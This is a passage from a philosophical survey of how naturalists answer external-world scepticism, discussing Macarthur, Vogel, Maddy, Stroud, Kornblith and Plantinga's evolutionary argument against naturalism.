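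This is a serious difficulty for Macarthur. If the doubt comes from treating experience as only a cause, a scientific naturalist can avoid it by saying that experiences have content and can be reasons. If it comes from the fact that different causes can have the same effect, naturalism did not produce it, because nearly everyone accepts that fact.

### Justification without reasons from experience

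A naturalist can also reject premise 4. Davidson denied that our reasons have to come from experience. He thought an interpreter can make sense of what a speaker says only by finding him mostly right about the things that cause him to speak. Davidson concluded that most of our beliefs about the world are true, so that beliefs can support one another without help from experience. Echeverri points out that Davidson reaches this conclusion from an outside point of view. The interpreter sees both the speaker and the things he is talking about, and a sceptic will ask why the interpreter may trust what she sees.

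Reliabilists go further and deny that justification requires reasons. If they are right, the argument fails even if experience is only a cause of belief, because a reliable cause is enough for justification.

But a Humean sceptic can accept the reliabilist's use of the word "justified" and still maintain that nobody has any *reason* to believe anything about the world. That would be unwelcome. If you ask a woman why she thinks the last bus has gone, she may say that she saw it leave, and she means this as a reason. If seeing it leave only caused her belief, her answer would be more like "a hypnotist made me believe it", except that seeing usually leads to true beliefs. The reliabilist will reply that this difference is what matters.

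Macarthur's 2006 paper may help explain why many people find this unsatisfying. He relates scepticism to two kinds of self-knowledge, and says that earlier answers failed because people can take two stances towards themselves. One way to develop this, though perhaps not his, is to compare a woman who examines herself as an optician would with a woman who is making up her mind. The first can discover that her eyes cause mostly true beliefs. The second cannot just wait to see which belief her eyes will cause. She wants to know what counts for and against a belief. She may treat the first woman's findings as a reason to trust her eyes, but those findings also come from observation.

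### Whether naturalist replies beg the question

Naturalists often respond to scepticism with more science. The usual complaint is that this begs the question because the sceptic doubts science, but the argument from premises 1 to 4 suggests another way it could do so. The naturalist's own view of experience is supposed to prevent any observation from being a reason for belief, including the observations of vision scientists. Suppose she accepts that view and cites experiments that found eyesight to be reliable. The scientists had to read their instruments, and on her view their experiences of doing so caused what they wrote down but gave them no reason to believe it. She has no reason to believe their results either until she has shown that experience can be a reason.

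But not every use of science begs the question. This argument is a reductio, like the one Quine allowed the sceptic, so the naturalist may cite anything in her own view when looking for a mistake in the argument. She can point out that vision scientists attribute content to perception, or that psychologists explain actions by reasons. She would beg the question only if she accepted all the premises and then cited the reliability of eyesight as a reason to reject the conclusion.

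### Liberal naturalism

Macarthur is himself a liberal naturalist, so he counts reasons, persons and values as part of nature whether or not scientists need to mention them. In his review of Jack Ritchie's *Understanding Naturalism* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he objects to the assumption that we should look to science alone to make sense of ourselves and our world.

Macarthur's main example in a 2019 paper is persons. Scientists do not posit persons to explain their data, as they once posited atoms. We acknowledge one another as rational agents when, for instance, we argue or make promises. Many philosophers have thought that we must choose between this ordinary picture of human beings and the scientific one. Friedman (2023) quotes Paul Giladi's statement of that choice and presents liberal naturalism as a way to avoid it. If the liberal naturalist is right, a woman's experience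 can be her reason for believing that there is a cup even if no scientist ever describes it as a reason.

It is hard to say exactly what liberal naturalists are committed to. In *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, the review of *Naturalism and Normativity*, a later collection edited by De Caro and Macarthur, treats liberal naturalism as a range of attempts rather than a precise doctrine. Friedman also discusses Ram Neta's objection that the position is incoherent. The objection is understandable, because if scientists do not study reasons and nobody can explain them in scientific terms, it is unclear how reasons differ from the supernatural things that liberal naturalists reject. A liberal naturalist can answer that a ghost would be an extra cause, able to move objects that physicists thought they understood, whereas a reason to believe in cups would not move anything.

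Liberal naturalism may also differ less from scientific naturalism than it seems to. In a 2008 paper, Macarthur argued that Quine's slogans, such as "philosophy is continuous with science", are implausible on a strong reading, and that a mild reading is plausible but suggests a more liberal view. Someone who accepts the mild reading and counts psychology and anthropology as sciences already believes in many of the things liberal naturalists want to include.

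Even if liberal naturalism is coherent, it does not answer the sceptic. It may allow experience to be the right sort of thing to be a reason, but it does not follow that any particular experience is a good one. In the same way, a judge may allow an eyewitness to testify, but the jury still has to decide whether to believe him. A lifelong dreamer would also have experiences of the right sort. Liberal naturalism removes the doubt that comes from thinking of experience as nothing but a cause, but it does not answer the dream argument or Agrippa's trilemma.

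Macarthur himself does not seem to disagree. McDowell is a liberal naturalist, and Macarthur concluded in 2003 that McDowell had only reached a stand-off with the sceptic. Macarthur later edited *Living Skepticism* (2022) with Stephen Hetherington, a collection that opposes the habit of dismissing scepticism as an embarrassment or an overreaction.

### Rea on choosing naturalism

Michael Rea, in *World Without Design* (2002), raised a different problem, which concerns the decision to be a naturalist in the first place. In outline, he argued as follows:

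1. Nobody can weigh evidence unless she already treats some sources, such as perception or memory, as evidence.
2. A research programme is a set of dispositions to treat certain sources in this way.
3. So nobody can adopt her most basic research programme because the evidence supports it.
4. Naturalism is the research programme of treating the methods of science, and nothing else, as basic sources of evidence.
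5. So no evidence could support adopting naturalism.

Premise 4 may seem odd, because most people think of naturalism as a claim about the world. Rea defends the premise by arguing that a naturalist is supposed to follow science wherever it leads. If she committed herself to the claim that everything is made of matter and physicists later refuted it, she would have to side with them.

Rea added that naturalists must give up realism about material objects. If someone squashes a clay statue, the statue ceases to exist but the clay survives. Rea thought we can believe that statues or any other material objects are real only if we believe there are facts about which changes they could survive. He called these facts intrinsic modal properties and argued that scientific methods cannot discover them. He thought naturalists would have to give up realism about other minds as well. This would bring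 them close to the sceptic's position without any premise about causes and reasons.

Carrier (2003) rejects all of this in *Defending Naturalism as a Worldview*. He argues that everyone finds "basic empiricism" appealing, that naturalism as a worldview follows from applying it to the facts, and that naturalists can discover intrinsic modal properties. An engineer can discover what load a beam would survive, but when someone squashes the statue, we observe only that the clay has changed shape. Whether an object has ceased to exist seems to be a further question, so Carrier needs more than examples from engineering.

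Carrier has a stronger case when he denies that naturalism can only be a research programme. In the 2005 exchange, he grants that if "naturalism" means accepting whatever scientists discover, it is a method and not a view about what exists. He sees no reason why scientists could not discover something supernatural. But he says that naturalists today do not use the word this way. They claim that nothing supernatural exists, and they could turn out to be wrong.

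His appeal to basic empiricism is weaker as a reply to a sceptic. Everyone's finding a way of forming beliefs attractive does not show that it leads to truth, just as our inability to give up the belief in bodies does not show that bodies exist. However, Rea's first three steps apply to every research programme. A theist who treats religious experience as a basic source of evidence could not have adopted that policy on the basis of evidence either, so the argument does not single out naturalism.

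Naturalism differs from most research programmes in excluding every source of evidence except science. Nearly everyone trusts their eyes, but far fewer people believe that scientific methods are the only basic source of evidence. A naturalist can support this restriction by comparing how well astronomers and astrologers have predicted events. This comparison does not beg the question against an astrologer, who also relies on his eyes to find out what happened, but it would beg the question against a sceptic who denies that observation gives anyone a reason to believe anything.

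## 1990 to 2022: naturalists answer from inside inquiry

External-world sceptics deny that observation supports beliefs about the world, but they usually grant that we know our own experiences, and they reason much as everyone else does. Some philosophers have therefore argued with them as scientists argue with one another, by asking which theory best explains what both sides accept. Other naturalists think no inquirer has reason to provide what the sceptic asks for.

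### The world as the best explanation

Someone who wakes to find both the street and the roofs wet will conclude that it rained, not that a water cart went by, because rain explains more of what she sees. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation. Vogel (1990) used it against the sceptic in *Cartesian Skepticism and Inference to the Best Explanation*. Jiménez-Rolland reports that Vogel allowed that a sceptical hypothesis might explain your experiences, but denied that the evidence supports it as well as it supports belief in an external world. *Skeptical Thoughts Concerning Explanationism and Skepticism* lists Laurence BonJour, William Lycan and Kevin McCain among the others who have defended this kind of reply.

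A vague sceptical hypothesis explains very little. The hypothesis that a demon causes all our experiences, for example, does not explain why a coin looks round from above and elliptical from the side. A sceptic can do better by copying the structure of the ordinary explanation. Suppose that a computer keeps a file for every object we believe in and uses the files to work out which signals to send to a brain. The coin's file has one entry for the coin's shape and another for its location. Each step in the ordinary explanation then has a counterpart in the sceptic's, so the sceptic's hypothesis explains whatever the ordinary one does.

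Vogel argued that even this hypothesis is worse, because it needs additional laws and explains nothing more with them. A round coin behaves like a round thing because it is round, and much of that behaviour follows from geometry. The file is not round, so the sceptic needs a law to explain why it produces experiences of something that behaves as if it were. Similarly, we never seem to see two coins in exactly the same place, and the ordinary explanation is that two solid things cannot be in one place at once. Two files could have the same entry for place, so the computer needs a rule against it.

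If the argument works, it gives us a reason to reject the computer hypothesis that does not come from looking at coins. Silins said such a reason must exist, since Moore's experience of his hands could not provide it.

### Whether good explanations tend to be true

The laws of probability show what the argument has to assume. Let R be the hypothesis that there is a real world, S the computer hypothesis and E our experience. Then:

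P(R | E) ÷ P(S | E) = [P(E | R) ÷ P(E | S)] × [P(R) ÷ P(S)]

If both hypotheses predict our experience equally well, the first fraction on the right is 1, and the experience doesn't change their relative probability. The additional laws can count against S only by making it less probable from the start. So Vogel must assume that hypotheses with fewer independent laws are more likely to be true. Russell saw no reason to believe this about nature, and the sceptic can ask Vogel to give one.

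In 2026, Wolfgang Schwarz gives an example that helps to answer her. There are possible worlds exactly like ours until today in which everything turns into plum jam tomorrow. They fit all our evidence, and however we count them, there are at least as many of them as worlds that carry on normally. We should still give them almost no credence, so we must have thought them very improbable before we had any evidence. Anyone who expects tomorrow to be ordinary therefore already prefers some hypotheses to others that fit the evidence equally well.

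This is a good reply to a sceptic who accepts our usual ways of reasoning and claims only that they do not support belief in bodies. Vogel later called such a sceptic "domestic". The explanatory argument does not beg the question against her, because its premises describe only experience and she accepts its form of inference. If the details are right, it refutes her argument and might even persuade her. A sceptic who rejects inference to the best explanation altogether can resist the argument, but her doubt then extends to her own mind, and she will have trouble explaining, for example, why she expects her headache to fade.

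Schwarz's example shows that we need some preferences among hypotheses, but it doesn't show that we should prefer fewer laws. Vogel also has to show that the ordinary hypothesis is more probable than all the sceptical hypotheses together, because there are many of them and it could be more probable than each one but still probably false. Suppose a detective thinks there is a 30% chance that the gardener is guilty and a 10% chance for each of seven other suspects. The gardener is the leading suspect but is probably innocent.

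In *Effective Sceptical Hypotheses*, Reynolds rejects the whole approach. He points out that the familiar sceptical arguments all offer explanations of our experiences. He thinks this misleads us into treating our perceptual beliefs as explanations too. On his view, the perceptual justification for those beliefs does not depend on comparing explanations. That seems right about a child who sees a dog, but Vogel's argument could still help an adult who has heard of the demon and wants a reason to dismiss it.

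A defender of Stroud would find this answer the closest to what Stroud asked for, since it uses no knowledge of the world to explain our knowledge of the world. But he would object, as Stroud argued, that if countless theories fit our data and we keep ours because it suits us, our belief depends on a fact about us, not about the world. Vogel can reply that the number of laws a hypothesis needs is not a matter of taste, but he still has to explain why the world should have few laws.

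### Maddy's inquirer

Some naturalists doubt that explanation is enough even in science. In *Second Philosophy*, a 2003 London lecture, Maddy uses the history of the atom as her example. By 1900 chemists and physicists could explain a wide range of facts by supposing that matter is made of atoms, yet in 1904 the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald was still warning students not to mistake this picture for reality. Jean Perrin then prepared tiny particles of uniform size and weight and studied how they spread out in a liquid, where gravity pulled them down and collisions with molecules scattered them. Because he knew the particles' weight, he could work out the molecules' masses, and his results matched the theory's predictions. In 1908 Ostwald accepted that experimenters had proved that atoms exist.

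Maddy concludes that Perrin's detailed evidence established that the atomic theory was true, which its explanatory success had not done. If she is right, Vogel expects explanation to establish that bodies exist, though it could not establish that atoms do. Vogel could answer that Perrin's measurements convinced people because atoms explained them so exactly. But no further measurements could decide between bodies and the computer, since the computer would produce the same readings.

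Maddy, a philosopher of mathematics at the University of California, Irvine, set out her alternative in the lecture and developed it in the books *Second Philosophy* (2007), *What Do Philosophers Do?* (2017) and *A Plea for Natural Philosophy* (2022). She presents it by imagining an inquirer and working out how this person would respond to various philosophers.

The inquirer begins by trusting common sense and what she sees, and corrects either when she finds a reason to. Out of curiosity, she makes careful observations, runs experiments and builds theories. She also studies and improves her own methods. When asked why she believes that water is H₂O, she describes what happens when an electric current passes through it. She does not answer that the belief is scientific, and she needs no general account of what science is. She rejects astrology because of what she knows about stars and people,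 and because astrologers contradict one another.

Descartes's narrator also wanted to improve the sciences, but he decided to set aside every belief open to the slightest doubt. He thought childhood had left him with deep prejudices about the physical world. Maddy's inquirer had false beliefs as a child too, but she discovered her mistakes using the methods he wants her to suspend. She would still try his method if it produced reliable results, so she reads on, but she finds his arguments unconvincing. Maddy therefore called her a "Second Philosopher", for whom philosophy does not come before science. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *A Plea for Natural Philosophy and Other Essays*, Maddy later decided that Descartes was the wrong contrast, since he philosophised in order to change physics. She now uses Kant as the contrast instead.

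### The demand to justify everything at once

When someone asks the inquirer whether she knows that she has a hand, she explains how light, eyes and brains work, and what can interfere with them. She checks the lighting, makes sure no drug is affecting her, and concludes that she knows. She can rule out ordinary dreams in a similar way, by doing things she has never been able to do in one. But she admits that no check can rule out a dream that would pass every check.

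The sceptic concludes that she does not know she has a hand. Stroud defended this step by distinguishing what we may properly claim to know from what we do know. A passenger on a bus that is filling up may take a decent seat without working out which is best. Similarly, a witness may properly say he knows he dined with the defendant without having ruled out that he dreamed it. Stroud's sceptic thinks the witness is speaking loosely for practical purposes, and that without practical pressures we would have to rule out every possibility of error.

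Maddy's inquirer tests this idea by imagining a shop. An assistant bites each coin to see whether the metal is pure. The shopkeeper has an optical device that detects better fakes, a chemist knows of fakes that would pass both tests, and a physicist knows of variations that no chemist could detect. Each can see that the one before was speaking loosely. But nobody has to show that she is not dreaming, however strict the tests become. When a person looks at her own hand in good light, it is hard to think of a stricter test.

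This example weakens the claim that the sceptic only takes our own standards further. The sceptic can reply that the physicist ignores dreams because she takes the physical world for granted. That is true, but it means the sceptic needs another argument for the sceptical standard.

Stroud's own reason was that philosophers want to understand all our knowledge of the world at once, so they may not use any of it in the explanation. Maddy's inquirer finds this demand "barmy", because she would have to explain something without using any of her best explanatory methods. In *What Do Philosophers Do?* Maddy calls this demand the "from scratch" challenge. Her inquirer cannot meet it, but she does not see this as a reason to doubt or change her methods.

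Maddy has a good reason for thinking the failure does no harm. A test can reveal a person's ignorance only if someone who knew more might have done better. The sceptic's rules exclude everything anyone has learned about the world, so every inquirer would fail, the best physicist along with the worst astrologer. Like Roxanne's test of her fuel gauge, which every gauge would pass, this test is worthless because it cannot distinguish the reliable from the unreliable.

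Stroud's complaint that externalists reach only a conditional conclusion applies to the inquirer too. She seems no better off than a man who uses clear and distinct ideas to show that God guarantees them, since each can say only "if my theory is true, I know". Maddy answers that the inquirer has plenty of evidence that the man is wrong, and that Stroud is again asking her not to use it. Maddy is right that the comparison adds no new argument, but it does show that the inquirer cannot rest her case on using her methods to confirm their own reliability, since the man can do the same with his.

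Maddy says that her inquirer "cannot honestly claim to have answered the sceptic's challenge". The inquirer does not beg the question, because she does not offer her account of vision as a refutation. She can explain how people come to know about hands, which was Higginbotham's version of the task. She can also help someone who thinks their beliefs are no good without a defence from scratch.

### Whether she can have hands and no case against the vat

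In his review of *What Do Philosophers Do?*, Alexander Jackson (2017) agrees that one may answer the from-scratch challenge with "no thank you". But he says this is not an adequate response to a valid argument with plausible premises. Someone who rejects the sceptic's conclusion has to say which premise is false.

Jackson thinks Maddy would reject the premise that knowing you have hands requires knowing that you are not a brain in a vat (BIV). She holds that we have strong evidence that we have hands but none that we are not BIVs. He takes her to be recommending the thought "Maybe I'm a BIV, but I have hands", which he finds incoherent. Having hands obviously implies not being a handless brain, so evidence that you have hands ought to bear on whether you are one. Maddy replies that sceptics designed the vat hypothesis so that nothing could count against it. Jackson objects that this only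 restates what she needed to explain. Crispin Wright can explain it, because he thinks experience supports belief in hands only for someone already entitled to dismiss the vat hypothesis, but Maddy rejects that requirement.

In his 2019 review of the same book, Brian Weatherson finds two different replies to the sceptic. Maddy sometimes seems to reject closure, and at other times seems to allow that we may know we are not in a vat even though we cannot defend this to the sceptic's satisfaction. Weatherson warns that rejecting closure would create a problem for her inquirer, who relies on logic and mathematics to extend what she knows. If knowledge can be lost in an obvious deduction, the inquirer needs some way to tell which deductions are safe.

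The 2003 lecture favours the second reply. On this reply, the inquirer cannot refute the demon hypothesis, but she thinks it is far more reasonable to believe that there is no demon than not to believe it. This position avoids the incoherent thought and is consistent with the laws of probability.

But the inquirer is then very confident of something for which, according to Maddy, she has no evidence. Maddy wrote in her syllabus for a 2013–14 seminar on scepticism that the inquirer insists on basing her beliefs on evidence and good reasons. The inquirer therefore needs a good reason that is not evidence. She might use Wright's entitlement, Schwarz's low starting probabilities or Vogel's argument about additional laws. Maddy has shown that the inquirer need not produce this reason before she begins inquiring, but not that she can do without one.

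Maddy also tries to explain why the sceptic's premise is tempting. She thinks we assume that really good evidence would support a belief whatever our senses were like and however the world worked. No ordinary evidence is like that. We can read the temperature from a column of mercury only because mercury expands when it gets warmer, and we do not think less of thermometers for it. Jackson replies that many philosophers would think this diagnosis gets the nature of evidence wrong, because they deny that our evidence depends on our circumstances in this way. They think that a brain in a vat would have just as much reason as we do to believe that it had hands.

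### Defending one belief at a time

Weatherson describes the inquirer as willing to test any belief while taking others for granted. Jackson reports that the inquirer never reaches a belief she cannot defend further. She can support a simple perceptual belief by using other perceptions and the science of vision to show that the usual causes of error are absent. That science also depends on perception, but Maddy thinks the reasoning is not objectionably circular as long as the inquirer defends only one belief at a time.

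This is a reasonable account of how to find particular mistakes. An inquirer who suspects that the light is making a white wall look pink can check by taking a piece of the plaster outside. The account is a weaker answer to Agrippa's trilemma. If she defends A by citing B, B by citing C, and later C by citing A, she has defended only one belief at a time, but her reasoning is still circular. Her checks would also miss an error that affected all of them equally.

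Maddy can answer that the sceptic's own starting point has the same problem. Jackson summarises her argument that introspection, like perception, is fallible, so perception presents no special difficulty. Liston (2024), in *Penelope Maddy's A Plea for Natural Philosophy*, describes how she uses this point against Hume. On her reading, Hume ended in scepticism because he began by observing only his own mind. Thomas Reid used both inner and outer observation, and could explain illusions by comparing several sources. Maddy therefore counts Reid rather than Hume as the ancestor of her kind of naturalism. The Notre Dame reviewer defends Hume, suggesting that he may have gone back to check his starting point later in the *Treatise*, as Maddy's inquirer does.

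The argument about introspection works against anyone who trusts introspection because she thinks it cannot be wrong. But a more careful sceptic can admit that she sometimes misjudges her own experiences and still point out that a dream could contain the same experiences.

Jackson also objects, using Alston's distinction between having a justified belief and being able to justify it. Most people know that they have two hands, even though they could not say how they know. Maddy describes how a careful inquirer defends her beliefs, whereas the sceptical argument is about what it takes to know. If knowledge does not require such a defence, people who have never studied vision can still have knowledge despite the sceptic's argument, but not because of the inquirer's impressive account of light and retinas.

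### What Stroud still wanted

Stroud himself replied to Maddy in *Comments on Penelope Maddy's What Do Philosophers Do?* (2018). He suggested that philosophers who study human knowledge mainly want to understand how we know what we do, given the difficulties that seem to arise naturally in their explanations, rather than whether anyone knows anything about the world. So it would not satisfy him to hear that we may go on believing that hands exist.

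Maddy can reply that her inquirer does explain how we know, and avoids the difficulty Stroud found in Quine's talk of projection. The inquirer asks how people detect bodies with their senses and studies, for instance, how infants perceive objects before they can talk. In Maddy's account, stimulation of the retina is one event in a causal chain, not evidence for a theory. She points out that Stroud had no objection to this kind of research. Both of them distrusted the completely general question, although Stroud suspected that it was incoherent and Maddy thinks it is merely misguided.

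The remaining disagreement is therefore small but hard to settle. A defender of Stroud will say that each of the inquirer's explanations takes for granted some knowledge that another explanation has to account for, so she never understands how people know anything about the world at all. Maddy will say that once each piece of knowledge has been explained, there is nothing left to explain. Her answer is plausible for most subjects. If someone has explained why each of five people came to a party, it would be odd to ask why the group came. Her answer is less convincing if the explanations depend on one another, as when each guest came only because another was coming.

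Annalisa Coliva raises a related problem in *What Do Philosophers Do? Maddy, Moore and Wittgenstein* (2018). She and Maddy both admire Moore's defence of his claim to know that he had hands. Coliva reads Moore as holding that a person can know something without being able to prove that she knows it. This protects ordinary knowledge, but the sceptic can grant that we have it and still ask what right we have to *claim* it.

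In *Replies to Coliva, Leite, and Stroud* (2018), Maddy questioned Coliva's view that Moore was arguing against idealists and not sceptics. Coliva (2024) defended her reading and added that Moore did not dismiss Descartes's doubt as illegitimate or nonsensical. If she is right, Moore is a less useful ally for Maddy, because he accepted the sceptic's challenge as fair and thought he could not meet it, but still held that he knew he had hands.

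### Kornblith on persuading the sceptic

Kornblith treats knowledge as a natural phenomenon to investigate, like a chemical element, and is more dismissive of the sceptic than Maddy is. In 2021 he argued that nobody can rationally persuade a sceptic who has no beliefs and makes no inferences. His argument is sound for that kind of sceptic, and it follows that we probably can't learn anything about knowledge from our failure to convince her. A mathematician couldn't convince her that two and two make four, but nobody would conclude that arithmetic is in doubt.

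But the argument does not cover the external-world sceptic, whom Vogel tried to convince with premises about experience. If Vogel's argument fails, it will be because of a fault in his account of explanation, not because convincing this sceptic is impossible by definition. Calling the task impossible also does not help a non-sceptic who wants to know which premise of the standard sceptical argument is wrong. Jiménez-Rolland similarly argues that naturalists cannot dispose of scepticism just by refusing the sceptic's demands.

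Kornblith had given a different reason in 1999. He wrote that attempts to answer the sceptic have a history of failure, and that the way they failed makes the project itself look pointless. His case depends on how they failed, because a record of failure alone is also what we would expect if the sceptic were right. If philosophers failed because they accepted a standard that nobody could meet whatever they knew, Kornblith's point is much the same as Maddy's. It works against the demand for a proof from scratch, but he still has to answer the argument from plausible premises.

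A naturalist could answer the dream argument as reliabilists do, by denying that knowledge requires us to rule out that we are dreaming. He would then refute the argument without trying to persuade anyone. Refusing to argue with the sceptic does not beg the question, because someone who offers no argument cannot assume what is in dispute. He would beg the question if he offered research on perception as proof that the sceptic is wrong.

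Kornblith's impossibility argument does not affect Stroud, who was not trying to persuade anyone. According to a review of his essay collection *Philosophers Past and Present*, Stroud thought that in the purest form of the problem, each of us must work out alone how sense experience can justify us in believing the many things we think we know about the world. This version involves no opponent, so we cannot give up the task because an opponent is stubborn. A defender of Stroud would say that Kornblith has given a good reason not to debate with sceptics, but is wrong to treat it as a reason to stop thinking about scepticism.

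Kornblith would rather ask how well our faculties are suited to producing true beliefs, which is an empirical question. Psychologists can find out, for example, how accurately people judge distances by eye and when they go wrong. They can also study scepticism itself. *Replies to commentators*, published in 2024, defends a psychological account of why people find sceptical premises intuitive. The account relies on sensitivity, which is roughly Nozick's condition for knowledge. The paper applies the account to substantial sceptical hypotheses and treats milder ones separately.

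If people tend to doubt any belief they would have held even if it were false, that would explain why the vat scenario troubles them. It would also give them some reason to distrust their doubt, since Vogel's example of the forgotten glass of lemonade shows that we can know something we would have believed even if it were false. But explaining why a premise seems true does not settle whether it is true. A naturalist who takes up Kornblith's questions may also dislike the answers, because scientists could discover that our faculties are poorly suited to finding the truth.

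## 1993 to 2026: sceptical arguments built from evolution and physics

If scientists discovered that our faculties are poorly suited to finding the truth, a sceptic could argue from their results without mentioning dreams or demons, and a naturalist could not accuse her of ignoring science. But the sceptic would then face the charge of circularity herself, because she would have to explain how she can rely on science to show that nobody should rely on it.

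### Two ways for a sceptic to use science

Jiménez-Rolland argues that naturalism allows for such a sceptic, because naturalists are committed only to using science to find out whether we have any interesting knowledge, and the answer could be no. He describes two ways to reach that answer. A sceptic can assume, for reductio, that scientists know a great deal and derive that they know hardly anything. Or she can deny from the outset that scientific theories amount to knowledge, but agree that scientific methods are the best we have and use them to explain where the theories fall short.

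Mark Walker proposed a reductio in 2004. Biologists and cognitive scientists believe that some organisms can form only certain kinds of concept; dogs, presumably, will never think about prime numbers. Walker suggested that experimenters might discover similar limits in human beings, perhaps through genetic engineering or by extrapolating from computer science. They might learn, for example, that no human could formulate a complete theory of the universe. If they found such limits in one subject after another, this modest scepticism would become a general one. But people who could never understand the final theory of physics might still know ordinary facts, such as that their dog is in the garden.

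Jiménez-Rolland's example of the other route is Kyle Stanford, who looks to the history of science for evidence about scientists. Scientists have repeatedly accepted the best theory they could think of, and their successors have replaced it with a very different and more successful theory that nobody had conceived of. An astronomer puzzled by Mercury's orbit in 1860 could not have preferred Einstein's theory of gravity to Newton's, because Einstein's did not exist yet. Stanford concludes that we are not good at thinking of alternatives, and that we lack sufficient reason to think that even some of our most successful theories are approximately true. He recommends treating those theories as practical tools.

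This is a problem for anyone who infers that a theory is true because it is the best explanation, since the best explanation anyone has thought of may be worse than one nobody has thought of. Stanford directs his argument at scientists' beliefs about things they cannot observe. Jiménez-Rolland suggests that a fuller account of scientific practice might extend the doubt to most of common sense, but that would be hard to do because Stanford's evidence depends on ordinary knowledge. He knows that old theories failed because observers found planets in places the theories did not predict, and he knows what scientists once believed because he can read their books. If his argument also showed that nobody knows about planets or books, he would lose his evidence for it.

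### Plantinga's argument

Alvin Plantinga, who defends belief in God, has tried to cast doubt on all of a naturalist's beliefs with a single argument. He published it in 1991 and developed it in *Warrant and Proper Function* (1993). Related arguments had appeared earlier. According to Oppy, in *Anti-Naturalistic Arguments from Reason*, Arthur Balfour argued in 1879 that evolutionists start from certain basic beliefs, infer from them how nature produces beliefs, and then find that this account makes every basic belief doubtful. Russell's argument from physics against naive realism had a similar structure.

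Plantinga, in *Evolution versus Naturalism*, means by "naturalism" the belief that neither God nor anything like God exists. Someone could believe this without thinking that science is our best guide to what there is, though many people believe both. Let N be naturalism in his sense, E the claim that we evolved as biologists say, and R the claim that our faculties are reliable, so that the great bulk of the beliefs they produce are true. P(R|N&E) is the probability that our faculties are reliable, given naturalism and evolution. The argument runs:

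1. P(R|N&E) is either low or "inscrutable", meaning that we cannot tell what it is.
2. Anyone who accepts N and E and realises this has a defeater for R.
3. Anyone with a defeater for R has a defeater for every belief her faculties produce, which is all of them.
4. N&E is one of those beliefs, so she cannot rationally accept it.

To support step 1, Plantinga points out that natural selection can act on a creature's beliefs only through its behaviour. He quotes the philosopher Patricia Churchland, who wrote that a nervous system has to get the parts of the body where they should be, and that truth "definitely takes the hindmost". To keep the question impartial, he asks about creatures on another planet who evolved as we did. Either the content of their beliefs affects what they do, or it doesn't.

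Suppose that the meaning of a belief doesn't affect behaviour. Most naturalists think that a belief is a structure of neurons, and its electrical activity seems to move the muscles whatever the belief means. In the same way, a shouted warning may start an avalanche because of its noise, not its meaning. False beliefs would then do no harm, and natural selection would not remove them. Plantinga puts the probability that our cognitive faculties are reliable in this case at about 0.2.

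Now suppose that content does affect behaviour. A prehistoric man called Paul sees a tiger and runs away. He may believe that it is dangerous and want to live. But he may also think that it is a cuddly cat, want to pet it, and believe that the best way to pet it is to run away from it. Desires and beliefs produce actions together, so many false beliefs would have saved him if he had suitable desires. Plantinga still allows a probability of about 0.9 here, to be generous. He thinks it is hard to see how content could affect behaviour if beliefs are neural structures, so he gives this possibility, C, a probability of only 0.3. The result is:

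P(R|N&E) = P(R|N&E&C) × P(C|N&E) + P(R|N&E&not-C) × P(not-C|N&E) = 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.41

He calls the idea of an exact calculation "laughable" and says that other reasonable estimates would make little difference. But he notes that if C and not-C are equally likely, the answer is 0.55, so a modest change in the estimates makes the creatures' faculties more likely than not to be reliable.

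Plantinga's second calculation gives a much lower probability that a creature's faculties are reliable. He supposes that the neural properties of a belief determine its content, and that these properties help the creature survive whether that content is true or false. Each belief is then about as likely to be true as false. He thinks that a creature with reliable faculties would need at least three-quarters of its beliefs to be true. If it has 1,000 independent beliefs, the probability that this many are true is less than 10⁻⁵⁸.

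### Whether evolution makes reliable faculties unlikely

That tiny number is correct only if the beliefs are independent. A thousand readings from one thermometer are not independent, because a good thermometer gets most of them right and a broken one gets most of them wrong. Suppose there is an even chance that a creature's faculties are good, so that 95% of its beliefs are true, or bad, so that only 5% are. Each belief still has a 50% chance of being true, but the chance that at least three-quarters of them are true rises to about 50%. Plantinga could fairly reply that nobody should trust faculties with only an even chance of being good, but that argument depends on why the chance should be even, not on the 10⁻⁵⁸ figure.

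A belief would have an even chance of being true if its content had nothing to do with how it helps the creature survive. Many naturalists deny that content is irrelevant in this way. Suppose that a certain brain state usually occurs in a monkey when there is fruit on a branch, and makes the monkey reach for that branch. These facts may make it the belief that there is fruit there. If so, the monkey usually eats when the belief is true and goes hungry when it is false. Oppy defends a view of this kind, on which mental states are neural states that evolution and experience have shaped and that have suitable causal relations to the creature's surroundings. Plantinga allows that content may depend partly on the environment, but still treats truth as irrelevant to survival. He also objects that Fred Dretske's detailed attempt to explain how content could affect behaviour cannot distinguish between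 logically equivalent beliefs. This is a real difficulty for Dretske, but a monkey can be right about fruit without making such fine distinctions.

Paul's strange beliefs also become less plausible when we consider more than one action. If he wants to pet tigers and thinks running away is the way to do it, he will need another odd belief when he finds one asleep in his cave, and another when he has to warn his children. Plantinga saw this problem and looked for a systematic error instead. Perhaps Paul thinks everything is a witch, so he believes "that witch will eat me" where we would believe "that tiger will eat me". Nearly all his beliefs would be false, but he would behave as we do. He would still be right about where the dangerous things are and what they are likely to do. In *An Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism*, Plantinga (2000) replies that we could invent schemes of belief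 that lack even this loose accuracy and lead to the same behaviour. This shows only that such schemes are possible, whereas Step 1 requires that natural selection would be about as likely to produce them as to produce accurate ones.

Oppy gives a reason to think it would not. J. P. Moreland had suggested that a creature could survive just as well if it saw large things as small and small things as large. Oppy answers that such creatures would make mistakes about what to fight and what to flee that more accurate competitors would avoid. This is convincing for beliefs about predators, food and the layout of the ground, but it does not show that evolution made us reliable about metaphysics. Darwin wrote of his "horrid doubt" whether the convictions of a mind descended from lower animals are trustworthy. Plantinga notes that the philosophers Evan Fales and Omar Mirza think Darwin probably meant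 religious and philosophical convictions, not everyday beliefs.

In 2011 Plantinga gave a version of the argument in which R concerns only metaphysical beliefs, including naturalism. Oppy agrees that our faculties are unreliable about metaphysics, because metaphysicians disagree about almost everything, but he says they are just as unreliable if God exists. Someone can also know that her record in a subject is poor and still have good reasons for a particular belief. This version therefore supports modesty about metaphysics for theists as well as naturalists, but it doesn't challenge our beliefs about tigers.

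None of these replies begs the question. Plantinga uses evolutionary biology to support step 1, so a naturalist may use more of it to dispute that step.

### From a low probability to a doubt about everything

Plantinga thinks that once the naturalist grants step 1, she cannot regain trust in her faculties. Any argument she gave for trusting them, including one from psychological tests, would be epistemically circular, and she would have the same defeater for each of its premises. The defeater also applies to itself, since her reason for doubting her faculties came from those faculties. He thinks this leaves her doubting her doubts as well, without restoring her trust.

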